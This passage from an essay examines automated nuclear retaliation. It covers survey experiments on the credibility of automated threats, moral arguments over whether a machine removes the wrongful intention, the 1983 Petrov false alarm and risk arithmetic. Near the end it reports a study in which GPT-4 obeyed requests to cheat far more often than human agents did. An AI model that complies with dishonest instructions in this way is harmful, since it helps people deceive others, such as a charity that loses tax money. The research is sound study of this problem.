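Contrary to three of their predictions, automation didn't make Russia seem significantly more threatening, and it didn't significantly increase support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament. They think any explicit nuclear threat already alarmed people, which left little room for automation to add to the effect. This result favors a government tempted by automation, since an automated threat appears to provoke little more hostility than an ordinary nuclear threat would.

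#### Study 2

The sentence about a computer making the final decision was strongly worded, since a real system might well have an override. In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 British citizens, leaving out the sentences about who would make the final decision. Participants again found the automated threat more credible and thought an accident more likely. The difference in willingness to cross the line was in the same direction as before, but it was no longer statistically significant.

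#### Study 3

In October 2024, 117 members of the British Parliament took part in a study that used the wording of Study 2. Because the sample was small, each member read both versions, in random order.

Automation made almost no difference to what the politicians expected Russia to do. *Out of the Loop* gives their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use as 38.5 per cent for the threat without automation and 39.1 per cent for the automated one. Their estimates for a mistaken launch were 26.3 and 28.2 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Yet the politicians were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, equivalent to about ten people in a group this size changing their minds.

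The simple model of deterrence does not easily explain this. If the politicians thought nuclear use was equally likely in both cases, and the damage was the same, they had equal reason to back down in both. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer, and backed down to be safe. Or they may have thought that voters would forgive them more easily for giving in to something unprecedented. Both suggestions are plausible, but the experiment tested neither, and it needs repeating because the result rests on about ten people.

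The earlier version of the study also reports on a vaguer threat, which all participants read first. In it, Putin warned NATO against using missiles or aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons. After reading it, the politicians put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent. Making the threat explicit raised their estimate by about 4 points, and automating it added less than one more, so for these politicians, at least, what Putin said did more to make the threat credible than automating it did.

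### Proving that the machine exists

Participants in all three studies knew that the system was real and that Russia had switched it on, because they read this in the text. A government in a real crisis would have to find this out, and would have good reason to doubt it.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article by Schwartz and Horowitz for a wider audience, gives three reasons to doubt a state that says it has automated retaliation. Leaders dislike giving up personal control, so it is hard to believe one who announces having done so. A state won't show its enemies the software, because they might find a weakness in it. And if automated threats work, a state has a motive to claim that it has the machine without taking the risk of building it. Nikita Khrushchev remarked in 1959, a quarter of a century before the exercise that American intelligence tracked, that Soviet rockets would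 fire automatically.

A state could try to prove its claim by demonstrating the system, but the 1984 exercise shows that a test means little to observers who don't know what they are looking at. A leader could also stake his reputation on a public announcement, or let the enemy's spies find the evidence. Schwartz and Horowitz think the claim would be most believable coming from a leader who was losing a war or didn't trust his own army.

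Doubt would probably weaken the effect. If people who disbelieve the announcement treat it as an ordinary nuclear threat, then for a listener who thinks there is an even chance that the system is real, the 12.3-point effect in Study 1 shrinks to about 6. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that the enemy need not be certain, and that even a modest chance that nobody is in control may make a government more cautious. That may be true, but their experiments can't confirm it, because they never varied how sure the participants were that the system was real.

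Their results also provide little evidence about the threat that Kavka and the bishops discussed. Putin's threat in the scenario protects a conquest, and if he carried it out, a nuclear power would respond. A threat to retaliate for the destruction of one's own cities is easier to believe without any machine, so there is less doubt for automation to remove. Its main contribution there might be to keep retaliation possible after the leaders are dead, which the survey did not examine. Schwartz and Horowitz leave testing threats outside a crisis to later research. The participants were also answering a questionnaire about someone else's machine, without having to live beside one of their own or give an order with lives at stake.

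The studies also do not compare the four designs. Study 1 ruled out a human decision and Study 2 did not specify whether a human would decide, but they used different participants at different times, and neither mentioned an override. So nobody knows how much credibility a state would lose by telling its enemy that a human could still stop the launch.

A leader might avoid that loss by announcing an irrevocable device and secretly keeping an override. The enemy might be just as frightened, since it can't inspect the system, and only a few engineers and officers would need to know the truth. But if she survived an attack, she would have to decide whether to stop the missiles, which is the choice the machine was supposed to take away from her.

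## Does handing the threat to a machine remove the wrongful intention?

Suppose the leader switches on an irrevocable device, with no secret override, and tells the enemy about it. From then on, nobody in her country can start or stop the retaliation. She may claim to have escaped the most familiar moral objection to nuclear deterrence.

The Wrongful Intentions Principle applies to a leader only if she intends to do something wrong, and the wrong act here is retaliating after an attack. But with an irrevocable device, no person will retaliate. The last human act is switching the device on in peacetime. Nobody can intend to do something she knows she will never do, so the leader doesn't intend to retaliate and the principle doesn't apply to her.

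Lewis seems to concede this, since he counts automatic retaliation among the ways to deter without a conditional intention. The argument can also draw on a debate about punishment, in which philosophers have imagined devices that automatically harm anyone who commits a crime. Cogley (2017), in *Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment*, holds that people who set up such a device foresee the harm but don't intend it, because once they have programmed the device they have no further choice about whether to inflict the harm.

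### What happens to the three paradoxes

The second paradox was that a rational and morally good defender can't form the intention to retaliate. But she can switch on a device, just as she could press MacIntosh's button, for reasons that apply when she does it. She doesn't have to resolve to act against her judgement later. She can believe both before and after the attack that killing the enemy's civilians would be useless and dreadful.

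A defender who hands the threat to a machine doesn't have to corrupt herself either, so Kavka's third paradox no longer arises. Kavka proposed self-corruption only for a defender who had no other agent to carry out the retaliation, and a machine is such an agent. A fully automatic system also doesn't need crews who are, as Lewis put it, benefactors and fiends at once.

Strictly speaking, a defender with a reliable device is not in a Special Deterrent Situation, because she can prevent the attack without intending to retaliate, just as she could if a bluff would work.

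But this shows only that Kavka's argument does not make it impossible for a good person to switch on the device. If switching it on is gravely wrong, she will refuse for that reason. Whether the machine frees her from the second and third paradoxes therefore depends on how the first, that it can be right to intend what it would be wrong to do, applies to switching on the device.

Farrell points out in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence* (1990) that a person who relies on an ordinary threat may have to justify both making it and carrying it out, but with an automatic device has to justify only installing it.

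The first paradox disappears in its original form because there is no later act to condemn. This also rules out Lewis's answer, which was to approve of the intention and condemn the retaliation as separate acts. Building an irrevocable device is a single act that may prevent a war and may kill millions of people, so it needs a single moral verdict.

### A bomb with a trigger

Suppose a man is afraid of his neighbour. He hides a bomb in the bedroom of the neighbour's children, wires it to explode if the neighbour breaks into his house, and writes to tell the neighbour what he has done. He hopes it will never go off, but he has built it so that nobody can disarm it. One night, while the man is asleep, the neighbour breaks in and the bomb kills the children. The man intended them to die if his neighbour broke in, and he had already done everything needed to kill them, so he can hardly claim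 that being asleep shows he never intended their deaths.

The escape argument leaves out the difference between intending to do something later and intending that something will happen. The leader doesn't intend to do anything after an attack, but she does intend that millions of people will die if there is one, and she has arranged for it. It would be very strange if planning to kill them after an attack were wrong but setting up the killing in advance were not.

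Even if the principle's wording covers only a person's own future acts, the reasons behind it still apply to a leader who hands the threat to a machine. Most supporters of the Deontologist's Argument think that someone who intends a wrong has already committed herself to it. A leader who sincerely intends to retaliate may still relent when the time comes, but a leader who has switched on an irrevocable device can't, so on this account she is in a worse position.

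Cogley called the harm merely foreseen because nobody has a further choice once the device is programmed. But the man with the bomb has no further choice either, and he plainly intended the deaths. The lack of a later choice shows only that any intention must have come earlier, not that there was none.

A defender of the device could appeal instead to the leader's purpose, which is to frighten the enemy with the prospect of the killing. The killing itself does not serve that purpose, because it happens only after the device has failed to deter the enemy. If people intend only their ends and the means they choose, perhaps the leader intends the prospect and not the deaths.

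This is a better argument, but it doesn't depend on the machine. A president who sincerely resolves to give the order himself also wants only the prospect of retaliation. Kavka agreed that such a person needn't desire evil as an end or as a means, but still described him as intending to retaliate. It is hard to see why the appeal to purpose would clear the leader who uses a device but not this president, and if it clears both, she doesn't need the device.

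Dworkin's test gives the same result, because the owner of an automatic retaliator needs innocent people to stay in danger. If the enemy emptied its cities, a more advanced system might find new targets without asking him, but only because he had wanted a system that would do so.

### An owner with a whistle

The case changes if somebody can stop the machine. In *The Doomsday Machine*, Lawrence Alexander (1980), a legal philosopher, imagines a man who keeps crocodiles in the moat around his castle. He comes home to find them attacking a trespasser who had been warned about them, and he has a whistle that will call them off. If he must blow it, Alexander remarks, people may have "a great incentive" to build a device that nobody can call off.

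The question is easier for a nuclear leader than for the owner of a moat, because most of the people her machine would kill had no part in the attack. After an attack, she would have conclusive moral reasons to use the override. For the threat to be real, she has to intend beforehand not to use it. If Kavka was right that a rational and morally good person can't intend to fire, she can't intend to leave the override unused either, since she would have the same conclusive reasons against it. An enemy who knows about the override and thinks well of her will expect her to use it. The second and third paradoxes therefore return, but they now apply to leaving the override unused instead of to firing.

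She might object that failing to stop a launch only lets people die, which is often less bad than killing them. This is a poor defence for the person who stocked the moat, though it may be a good one for a stranger who happens to find the whistle.

Giving the override to somebody else doesn't help much. If she gives it to a decent officer, he will have the same problem she did. If she chooses a general known to be eager for revenge, the enemy has more to fear, but she is then relying on a vengeful person, which was the alternative to using a machine.

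She could also destroy the override while there is still peace, as someone might throw away the whistle. But she would do it because she knows that after an attack she ought to stop the launch, and probably would. She would be making sure in advance that she couldn't do her duty. She would still be deciding to let the launch go ahead, but earlier, when the decision is easier to make.

A real device might not stay irrevocable for long. A system built to run for 20 years needs power, spare parts and people to repair it. If it would stop working without them, whoever pays for the repairs could eventually disable it by no longer paying. A successor who keeps it running therefore can't say that the threat was entirely someone else's choice.

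### Neither an accident nor a later choice

Kavka distinguished the driver who speeds to hospital, deliberately taking the risk of killing someone, from the youth who joins a violent gang, risking that he will later kill someone deliberately. Switching on a retaliatory device doesn't fit either description well.

If the driver hits somebody by accident, his plan has gone wrong, but if the device destroys a city after an attack, it has worked as its builder intended. The device may also fire by mistake, which is closer to the driver's risk. The youth may one day choose to kill, but nobody on the leader's side will choose anything after her country is attacked. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the enemy will set the device off.

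Someone who hands a retaliatory threat to a machine is like a person who aims a hundred-chamber revolver with one bullet at a stranger and pulls the trigger. The shooter has finished acting before anyone knows the result, and if the stranger dies, nobody would call the death an accident. The comparison is imperfect because the shooter has no good reason to fire and the outcome doesn't depend on another person's crime. But it shows how someone can kill deliberately without being sure that anyone will die.

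This matters because Kavka's rule for catastrophes allows at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Suppose that the device, like the sincere intention, leaves a 1 per cent chance of an attack. One could measure the risk of evil in three ways:

- If only a human act after the attack counts, the risk is zero, and the device satisfies Kavka's limit more easily than the intention does.
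- If switching on the device counts as deliberate killing only when somebody dies, the risk is 1 per cent, the same as for the intention.
- If it is inherently evil to set a device to kill innocent people, whether or not it ever goes off, the leader is certain to do evil and the device breaks the limit.

Zero can't be right, because it would mean that the man who wired the bomb ran no risk of doing evil. To choose between the other two, an absolutist has to decide whether he did something evil when he wired the bomb or only when it exploded. Many people would say when he wired it. An absolutist who agrees should find the machine harder to accept than a sincere intention to retaliate, which at least need not lead to an evil act.

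### Alexander's satellite

So far the automatic threat has looked at least as bad as the sincere one. The best argument against this view comes from the theory of punishment. Alexander considered whether a harsh penalty for a small crime is always excessive. Most people he asked thought hanging pickpockets in Victorian England was excessive. He used the example without much concern for whether it had really happened.

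He then imagines a satellite that detects every crime and determines the offender's state of mind. If someone knowingly breaks the law without excuse or justification, the satellite immediately disintegrates him, even if he has only parked too long. Everyone knows about the satellite, and nobody can stop it once it has detected a crime. Alexander calls it the Doomsday Machine, although unlike Kahn's machine it kills only the offender.

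This sounds monstrous, so Alexander compares it with gentler cases. A burglar phones a homeowner, says that he has a weak heart and may die if he has to hunt for the valuables, and asks the owner to leave them in plain sight. The owner hides them on a high shelf and comes home to find the burglar dead. In another case, a man announces that he can't swim but will try to enter a moated castle as soon as it is empty. Alexander expects most readers to agree that the castle's owner needn't drain the moat. He then asks why the deaths caused by the satellite should count as excessive punishment if these deaths don't.

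Alexander considers several answers and rejects them. One is that the satellite never misses, whereas a criminal may escape the police, but the people he polled saw no moral difference if it detected only one crime in three. Another is that the satellite strikes at once, but they didn't mind a delay of a year, especially after he replaced the crocodiles with snakes whose venom took that long to kill. A third is that the moat stops the theft, while the satellite acts after the crime. Against this, Alexander imagines a thief stealing a diamond with a bomb inside and a notice saying so. The explosion would destroy the diamond along with the thief, but Alexander thinks the owner is entitled to take that risk with his own property.

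Alexander concludes that people may threaten and inflict more harm than an offender deserves, provided that the offender had no right to do the act that triggers the harm and had adequate notice of the threat. In his view, someone who goes ahead anyway has accepted a fair gamble with very poor odds. He applies this even to 500 sunbathers trespassing on the courthouse lawn. The sheriff may put an automatic machine gun on the roof, tell them that it will start firing in five minutes, and leave.

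Many readers will take the sunbathers as a reason to reject the theory. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, calls the theory part of an "Extreme Account" because of the results it would justify. Cogley attacks an earlier step. He considers a man who protects his rose bushes by moving them to an island already surrounded by sharks, and another who builds a moat and fills it with sharks. The first uses an existing danger while the second creates one, and Cogley thinks this may matter morally even if a thief would die in either case. A nuclear device, like the moat, is clearly a danger that somebody has created.

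The one difference that Alexander can't dismiss is that nobody has to act after the satellite detects a crime. He gives two reasons this might matter and says he isn't prepared to settle either. The first is that a judge who can still choose the sentence fixes the odds of the gamble himself rather than watching it play out. The second is that offenders may expect a human judge to relent, so they underestimate the danger and the gamble is unfair. If these objections are sound, Alexander writes, they are an incentive to take such punishments from ordinary humans and give them to "monsters or Doomsday Machines". In a note, he compares this to Kavka's argument about nuclear deterrence.

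### Is a punisher like a machine?

The philosopher Warren Quinn used automatic devices for a more modest purpose. Quinn (1985), in *Right To Threaten and the Right To Punish*, argues that the right to punish comes from the right of self-protection. In outline, as Finkelstein and Cogley describe the part played by the devices, his argument goes like this:

1. People may protect themselves by setting up devices that automatically harm those who wrong them.
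2. Setting up a system in which people threaten and carry out punishments is morally equivalent to setting up such devices.
3. People may therefore set up a system of punishment. If it didn't violate a criminal's rights to subject him to the threat, it doesn't violate them to punish him.

A nuclear leader should be wary of the second step. She needs building the machine to be permissible even though retaliating by hand would be wrong. If the two are morally equivalent and firing at a city is wrong, then building a device that will do it is also wrong.

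Farrell rejects the second step, which helps her argument. He imagines that you are on a desert island with one other person, and can stop him from trying to kill you only by installing a device that will kill him if he tries. Farrell thinks it is permissible to install it. Now suppose you threaten to kill him yourself instead. He ignores the threat and attacks, but you survive. He then has a complete change of heart, and you have conclusive evidence that he will never attack anyone again. Unless you think he deserves to die, you have no reason left to kill him. So you might be justified in installing a device that would kill him even though you wouldn't be justified in carrying out the same threat yourself.

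Farrell thinks people may carry out an ordinary threat only if doing so still protects someone. Suppose you could justifiably lock up an attacker for six months without having warned him, but you had threatened him with two years because nothing less was likely to deter him. If he attacks anyway, you may lock him up for the two years, since otherwise nobody will believe your threats and you will be in more danger. The leader of a destroyed country has little credibility left to preserve and few people left whom it could protect. On Farrell's account she would probably have no right to retaliate, but this alone wouldn't show that it had been wrong to install the device. The escape argument depends on the possibility that installing the device was permissible even if retaliating is not.

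Finkelstein explains that the gap appears because a device turns making the threat and carrying it out into one choice, made while there is still something to prevent. She objects that by relying on devices, Alexander and Quinn assume away the hardest question of how anyone can justify an individual act of violence once it no longer does any good. She therefore leaves devices out of her own theory and requires a separate human choice to carry out each threat.

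The same point counts against systems that are only partly automatic. Anthony Ellis had compared institutional punishment to a mechanical deterrent. *Who may carry out protective deterrence?* (2004) replied that moral agents have to carry out punishments, and that Ellis hadn't given those agents a justification for doing their legal duty. The team in Perimeter's bunker could make the same complaint. Even if Blair is right that they have only "mechanical procedures" to perform, their work helps to launch the missiles, and calling the system automatic gives them no justification for doing it.

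### Punishing the attacker's neighbours

Farrell defends the device on the island by comparing two risks. The device makes an innocent person safer, but it also makes a wrongdoer more likely to be harmed if he attacks. He has no right to attack, so the device doesn't take away anything he was entitled to.

An automatic nuclear retaliation device, like a sincere nuclear threat, makes people at home safer by endangering people on the other side, almost all of whom are just as innocent. Farrell limits his principles to threats against offenders for their own offences. He accepts that threatening an innocent person to deter someone else might conceivably be right in some circumstances, but says that these principles don't justify it.

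Alexander's theory allows a device to do far more harm, but it is no more help to the leader. A child in the enemy's capital hasn't done anything wrong, so Alexander's first condition fails. However much notice the leader gives, the child can't make herself safe by deciding not to attack, so she isn't gambling. Alexander says his devices are no threat to anyone who acts in ignorance, by mistake or with an excuse. He even has doubts about people who do wrong while sincerely believing they are in the right, and he includes ordinary soldiers on the wrong side of a war in that group. A device that met his conditions could kill the leaders who ordered the attack, but it would certainly have to spare the city and might have to spare the crews who launched the attack.

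Quinn starts from a right to protect oneself against people who commit crimes, so that right has the same limit. He also denied that it could justify punishing an aggressor solely to deter others, which he thought would be using the aggressor as a means. Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on punishment and using persons as means*, replied that it can, and that state officials may punish on the same ground to protect other people. Their dispute is about why one may punish an aggressor, so even if Otsuka is right, it doesn't follow that one may punish a person who has attacked nobody. His argument therefore doesn't extend to threatening a city, although such a threat is also a way of influencing somebody else.

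Cogley discusses a case much closer to nuclear deterrence. The philosopher David Boonin had objected that if self-defence justifies punishment, it would also justify a state in threatening to punish criminals' children. He supposed that for every child who suffered, five other innocent people would be spared. Cogley answers that when someone's wrongdoing makes harm to somebody inevitable, justice permits others to shift that harm onto the wrongdoer. Punishing the children might reduce the total harm, but reducing total harm is a different aim and needs its own justification.

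Lewis thought that revenge against a popular democracy would fall mostly on people who shared the blame for the attack, because citizens there support their government and accept some responsibility for what it does. He was distressed to think that Soviet officers who were ready to retaliate against America might therefore be in a better moral position, in this one way, than their American counterparts. He hoped that this wasn't so, and noted that even in a democracy the victims would include infants.

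Cogley quotes an example from Deirdre Golash which suggests that even a guilty citizen may not be a fair target. If Charles Manson's cellmate threatens your life, you may not kill Manson to distract the cellmate. Manson has done terrible things, but he isn't responsible for this threat. Similarly, a citizen who voted for a bad government hasn't ordered a nuclear attack by doing so.

The leader therefore can't justify a device aimed at cities as self-defence against the people it would kill. She can still argue that it saves many more lives than it endangers, as Kavka's rule for catastrophes allows. But if a sincere intention to retaliate would deter equally well and carry the same risks, that argument supports the intention just as strongly. To favour the machine on these grounds, she has to show that its expected result is better than the intention's. The figures for the invented country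 leave out the chance that the machine will fire when nobody has attacked.

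## Does automation add wrongs of its own?

An irrevocable device might fire when nobody has attacked. Another problem is that, even when it works perfectly, nobody can decide after a real attack to spare the people on the other side.

### The chance that somebody refuses

If retaliating would be wrong, a leader who might refuse is a safeguard. In the invented country, an attack and the retaliation for it would each kill 100 million people. A leader there who would refuse half the time saves an expected 500,000 lives and halves the danger her threat poses to the enemy's civilians.

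Other people could refuse too. Suppose a launch order has to pass through three officers, each of whom could stop it and would do so 20 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, the order gets through only 51 per cent of the time. Real officers would probably refuse less often, since armed forces select and train them to obey, but complete automation removes every officer who might refuse.

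A person can also change her mind for a reason nobody foresaw. She might learn after the first explosions that the attack was an accident, that a different country launched it, or that the enemy's generals have overthrown the government that ordered it. A fixed rule covers such facts only if its designers thought of them.

People can also behave worse than machines. Kroon's leader fires in anger, knowing that it is stupid, and an angry leader might destroy more than she planned. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, describes an argument that well-designed systems would follow the laws of war more consistently than soldiers, who suffer from fear, fatigue and a desire for revenge. He answers that machines don't seek revenge, but "neither can they recognize mercy". Consistency might be an advantage in a weapon with a legitimate target, but not in a device aimed at cities, because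 a machine that always carries out a wrongful order does more harm than soldiers who sometimes fail to.

Nobody knows how often commanders would refuse an order to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, since none has ever received one. The best-known case in which a person may have prevented a nuclear launch involved a false alarm.

### Sunlight on the clouds

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was working the night shift at a secret command centre near Moscow. The centre ran Oko, a system of satellites that watched for American missile launches. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says that he spent most of his time refining Oko's software, and that the Soviet Union had put the system into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

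A satellite signalled that a missile had taken off from an air force base in Montana, and then that four more had followed. The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", Petrov recalled in BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*. No rule limited how long he could think before reporting a strike, but he knew that every second he waited left the country's leaders with less time, and he said he felt as if he were "sitting on a hot frying pan".

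According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Petrov decided less than five minutes into the alert that it was false, which was largely a guess. His instructors had often told him that an American attack would be massive, and the alert showed only five missiles. Ground radar showed nothing, and he knew that Oko had flaws. Investigators later found that a satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from cloud tops.

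It is less clear what Petrov prevented. Schwartz and Horowitz write that he decided not to report the warning, and that a report could have led Soviet leaders to order retaliation immediately. But Russia Matters and Peace Magazine both say that the alert had already gone to the General Staff automatically, so his contribution was to judge it false rather than to keep it quiet. He had no power to launch anything himself. Blair thought that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had heard of an attack and had only a couple of minutes. Pavel Podvig, a scholar of nuclear security, disagrees, noting that at least three more levels of assessment stood above Petrov's centre. He believes that the Soviet Union would have fired only after nuclear explosions on its own territory. If Podvig is right, Petrov made a good decision, but the world could have survived a different one.

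Whether a machine in Petrov's place would have launched depends on the rule it followed. A device that fired on any satellite alert of the highest reliability would have started a war. One that also required confirmation from radar would have waited, as he did. Perimeter needed physical evidence of a nuclear explosion, so the sunlight on clouds that caused Petrov's false alarm could not have triggered it.

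Two of Petrov's reasons would be easy to program: a machine could check the radar and ignore attacks by only a few missiles. But somebody would have to think of those checks in advance, and an enemy who discovered the second one would know how many missiles it could fire without setting off the device. His other reason is harder to program because it was a doubt about the system giving him the information.

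More sensors make a false launch less likely but don't rule it out. In 1960 an American early-warning radar mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile. Outside the nuclear field, Schwartz and Horowitz cite the automatic flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, which caused fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, and the automated trading that wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes in 2010. The market recovered, but a city destroyed in a mistaken nuclear strike would not. They add that somebody might hack an automated system to start a war between two of his enemies.

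Systems that learn from data bring further problems. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, note that developers can examine written rules much more thoroughly than learned behaviour. Tamburrini (2023), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization of AI*, points out that even a very accurate classifier will sometimes be wrong, because it works statistically, and that it may make mistakes that no person would. Researchers got earlier image-recognition systems to identify school buses as ostriches by making barely visible changes to the pictures.

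### When would the device save lives?

Suppose the leader of the invented country replaces her sincere threat with an irrevocable device, which frightens the enemy more and cuts the chance of an attack from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If the device launches by mistake, the enemy will retaliate and 200 million people will die, 100 million on each side.

If the device never makes a mistake, expected deaths are 0.5 per cent of 200 million, or 1 million. Every tenth of a percentage point that it adds to the chance of a false launch, beyond the chance with a human in charge, costs another 200,000. Whether it saves lives overall depends on what the human would have done after an attack:

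| After an attack, the human | Expected deaths with the human | The device saves lives if it adds less than |
|---|---|---|
| always retaliates | 2 million | 0.5 percentage points |
| relents half the time | 1.5 million | 0.25 percentage points |
| always relents | 1 million | nothing (it can't save lives) |

If the human would always retaliate, the device only has to prevent more wars than it starts. It has to do better if she might relent. If it cut the chance of an attack only to 0.75 per cent, expected deaths would be 1.5 million even with a perfect machine, no improvement on a human who relents half the time.

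The totals also don't show who benefits. With a human leader who relents half the time, expected deaths are 1 million in her own country and 500,000 in the enemy's. A perfect device would reduce the first figure to 500,000 and leave the second unchanged, so only her own people would gain. If the device instead added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a false launch, total expected deaths would still fall, to 1.2 million, but the enemy's share would rise to 600,000. Dworkin asked how a state could justify its threat to the civilians it endangers. In this case, the leader would have to tell enemy civilians that she had put them in more danger to make her own citizens safer.

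Some of these quantities, such as the death toll, are easier to estimate than others, at least roughly. Russia Matters quotes a Stanford professor who thought a war in 1983 could have killed about 100 million people on the first day and a billion within months.

Nobody can estimate automation's effect on the chance of an attack precisely enough. Avin and Amadae write that even the overall likelihood of nuclear war is very uncertain. Nobody could detect a difference of half a percentage point in any historical record. The survey experiments on automated threats measured people's reactions to a threat made to protect a conquest, so they don't provide that estimate either. The chance that a human would relent is just as hard to estimate, and the leader herself may not know it.

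Engineers can say more about false launches, because they can run every recorded false alarm through the device's rule and see which ones would have made it fire. But an added risk of 0.5 percentage points over 20 years is about one false launch in 4,000 years. To show with the usual 95 per cent confidence that a device was at least that reliable, engineers would have to watch it run for about 12,000 years without a false launch. Simulations are quicker, but they test only the alarms that somebody has imagined, and Oko's designers had apparently not imagined this one.

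The human record doesn't prove much either. Early-warning systems have produced false alarms since about 1960, and nobody has launched a nuclear weapon because of one. That is reassuring, but it is statistically compatible with a more than 4 per cent chance of such a launch each year.

In *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*, a 2023 blog post for Rethink Priorities, Oliver Guest suggests that AI makes nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30 per cent more likely than it would otherwise be. He attributes roughly 30 per cent of that increase to states delegating launch decisions, which by his estimate makes war about 9 per cent more likely. He says these figures express his subjective views and don't come from a formal model.

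The leader would therefore be relying on a small difference between risks that she can't measure. If she later discovers that she misjudged them, she can revise a human system but not an irrevocable device.

### Does automation buy time?

The comparison changes if the human system is likely to cause a false launch. Leaders who think an attack would destroy their weapons or kill them before they could respond may decide to launch on warning. They would then have only minutes to tell a real attack from a false alarm, such as one caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds.

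Suppose that launching on warning carries a 0.4 per cent chance of a false launch, or 800,000 expected deaths, and that a device that waits for nuclear explosions carries a 0.1 per cent chance, or 200,000. If the leaders trust the device and stop launching on warning, the device saves an expected 600,000 lives from false launches alone. They can risk doubting an alarm because they know that retaliation will follow if the attack is real.

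Two insiders of the Soviet system said Perimeter was meant to give leaders more time, and Rethink Priorities also describes it as a safety measure. But in Rethink Priorities' account, the soldiers in the bunker decided whether to press the button. The leaders gained time because retaliation would still be possible after an attack, whether a person or a machine carried it out. Submarines at sea give leaders the same reassurance. Gaining time is therefore a good argument for a handover system, in which an officer still decides, but it gives little support to a device that nobody can stop.

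Automation might also give people more time to decide by analysing warnings faster. Tamburrini doubts that this would help much. Because a mistake could be catastrophic, people would have to check the machine's conclusion, and checking might use up the minutes saved. They would also need to understand how the machine reached it. A person recognises a cat by its whiskers, ears and tail, but a trained network may rely on scattered groups of pixels that mean nothing to people. Leaders could save time by trusting the machine, but then an officer in Petrov's position might believe a false alert. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that leaders probably would trust it, since people tend to question computers too little.

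### Who would answer for the deaths?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons could leave nobody to blame for the people they killed. He thought a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and he considered who that might be. The designers can't predict everything a learning system will do, and may have warned its users about this. The officer who sends the weapon out doesn't control its choices. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

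His argument barely applies to a fixed-rule device that retaliates after a real attack. The leader knew exactly what the device would do when she switched it on, so she is as responsible as the man who wired the bomb in the children's bedroom. The argument applies much better to a learning system that mistakes something harmless for an attack, because the leader didn't want that launch and the engineers may have been unable to foresee it.

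Filler replies that any such gap in responsibility comes from the choices of institutions and not from the technology. A navy captain who is asleep when her crew negligently causes a collision still loses her command, because she was responsible for the ship. In the same way, a commander who lets a machine act for her remains responsible for what it does. Filler thinks it is wrong to use a system whose behaviour nobody can reliably predict, and he blames the people who authorise its use anyway. He adds that an automated system may keep better records than a frightened officer, which would make it easier to hold those people to account.

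This answers the claim that nobody would be responsible, but it leaves open how much anyone would be responsible for. Suppose the leader's engineers told her that the risk of a false launch was one in 4,000 a year, and she accepted it. If the machine then kills 100 million people whose government had done nothing, she is to blame for running the risk. But running that risk seems different from ordering their deaths, and Sparrow could say that nobody is responsible for part of the wrong.

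Human systems leave similar gaps in responsibility. If Soviet officers had launched in good faith in 1983, when their warning system mistook sunlight for missiles, it would have been hard to say who was to blame. The Soviet authorities didn't want to assign blame even for the false alarm. Petrov, who had judged the alarm false, received no official reward, and he explained that if he had, "someone would have had to take the rap" for the fault.

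No court is likely to try anyone after a nuclear war, and the leader who switched on the device may have died years earlier. People would have to hold her to account while the device is waiting, which they can't do if it is as secret as Perimeter was. Filler worries mainly about this earlier stage. He compares military AI to a "moral car wash", because layers of calculation can make leaders feel that a technical process authorised the violence and that it wasn't really their own act.

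### What people ask machines to do

There is some experimental evidence for this worry, although the stakes were a few cents. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to roll a die ten times in private and report the results. They paid one US cent for a reported one, two cents for a two, and so on, so anyone could earn more by lying. In the first study, they divided 597 people into four groups:

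- Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest.
- Others had to tell a machine exactly what to report for each number, and about 75 per cent asked for honest reports.
- When people could only choose a set of examples for training the machine, about 50 per cent chose the honest set.
- The last group set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy.

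A second study of 801 people let most of them choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their results were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people can get the lie they want without asking for it.

They then compared machines with human agents. People wrote instructions for both in ordinary language, and in the die-rolling task there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than human agents. In a second task, people had to declare earnings subject to a 35 per cent tax, which went to the Red Cross. They wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and human agents 85 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference.

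Human and machine agents differed far more in how often they obeyed requests to cheat as much as possible, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. In the die-rolling task, human agents obeyed 42 per cent of the time and the language model GPT-4 obeyed 93 per cent. In the tax task, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. The human agents often refused even though they would have earned a bonus for obeying.

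Köbis and colleagues also let people choose an agent based on its past reports. People preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest human. This is the closest parallel to a leader choosing an agent to carry out retaliation. It suggests that she might accept a ruthless machine more easily than a ruthless general, although both would do the same thing.

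These results should be applied to the leader with caution. A person who lies about a die gains a few cents and knows that the lie will happen, whereas the leader hopes never to carry out her threat and may sincerely believe that it saves lives. She also has advisers and perhaps a parliament to satisfy, while the participants answered alone. Without a machine, she would usually order officers to fire the missiles rather than fire them herself. The closer comparison for her is therefore between instructing machines and instructing people, where the difference was small or absent, rather than the drop from 95 per cent.

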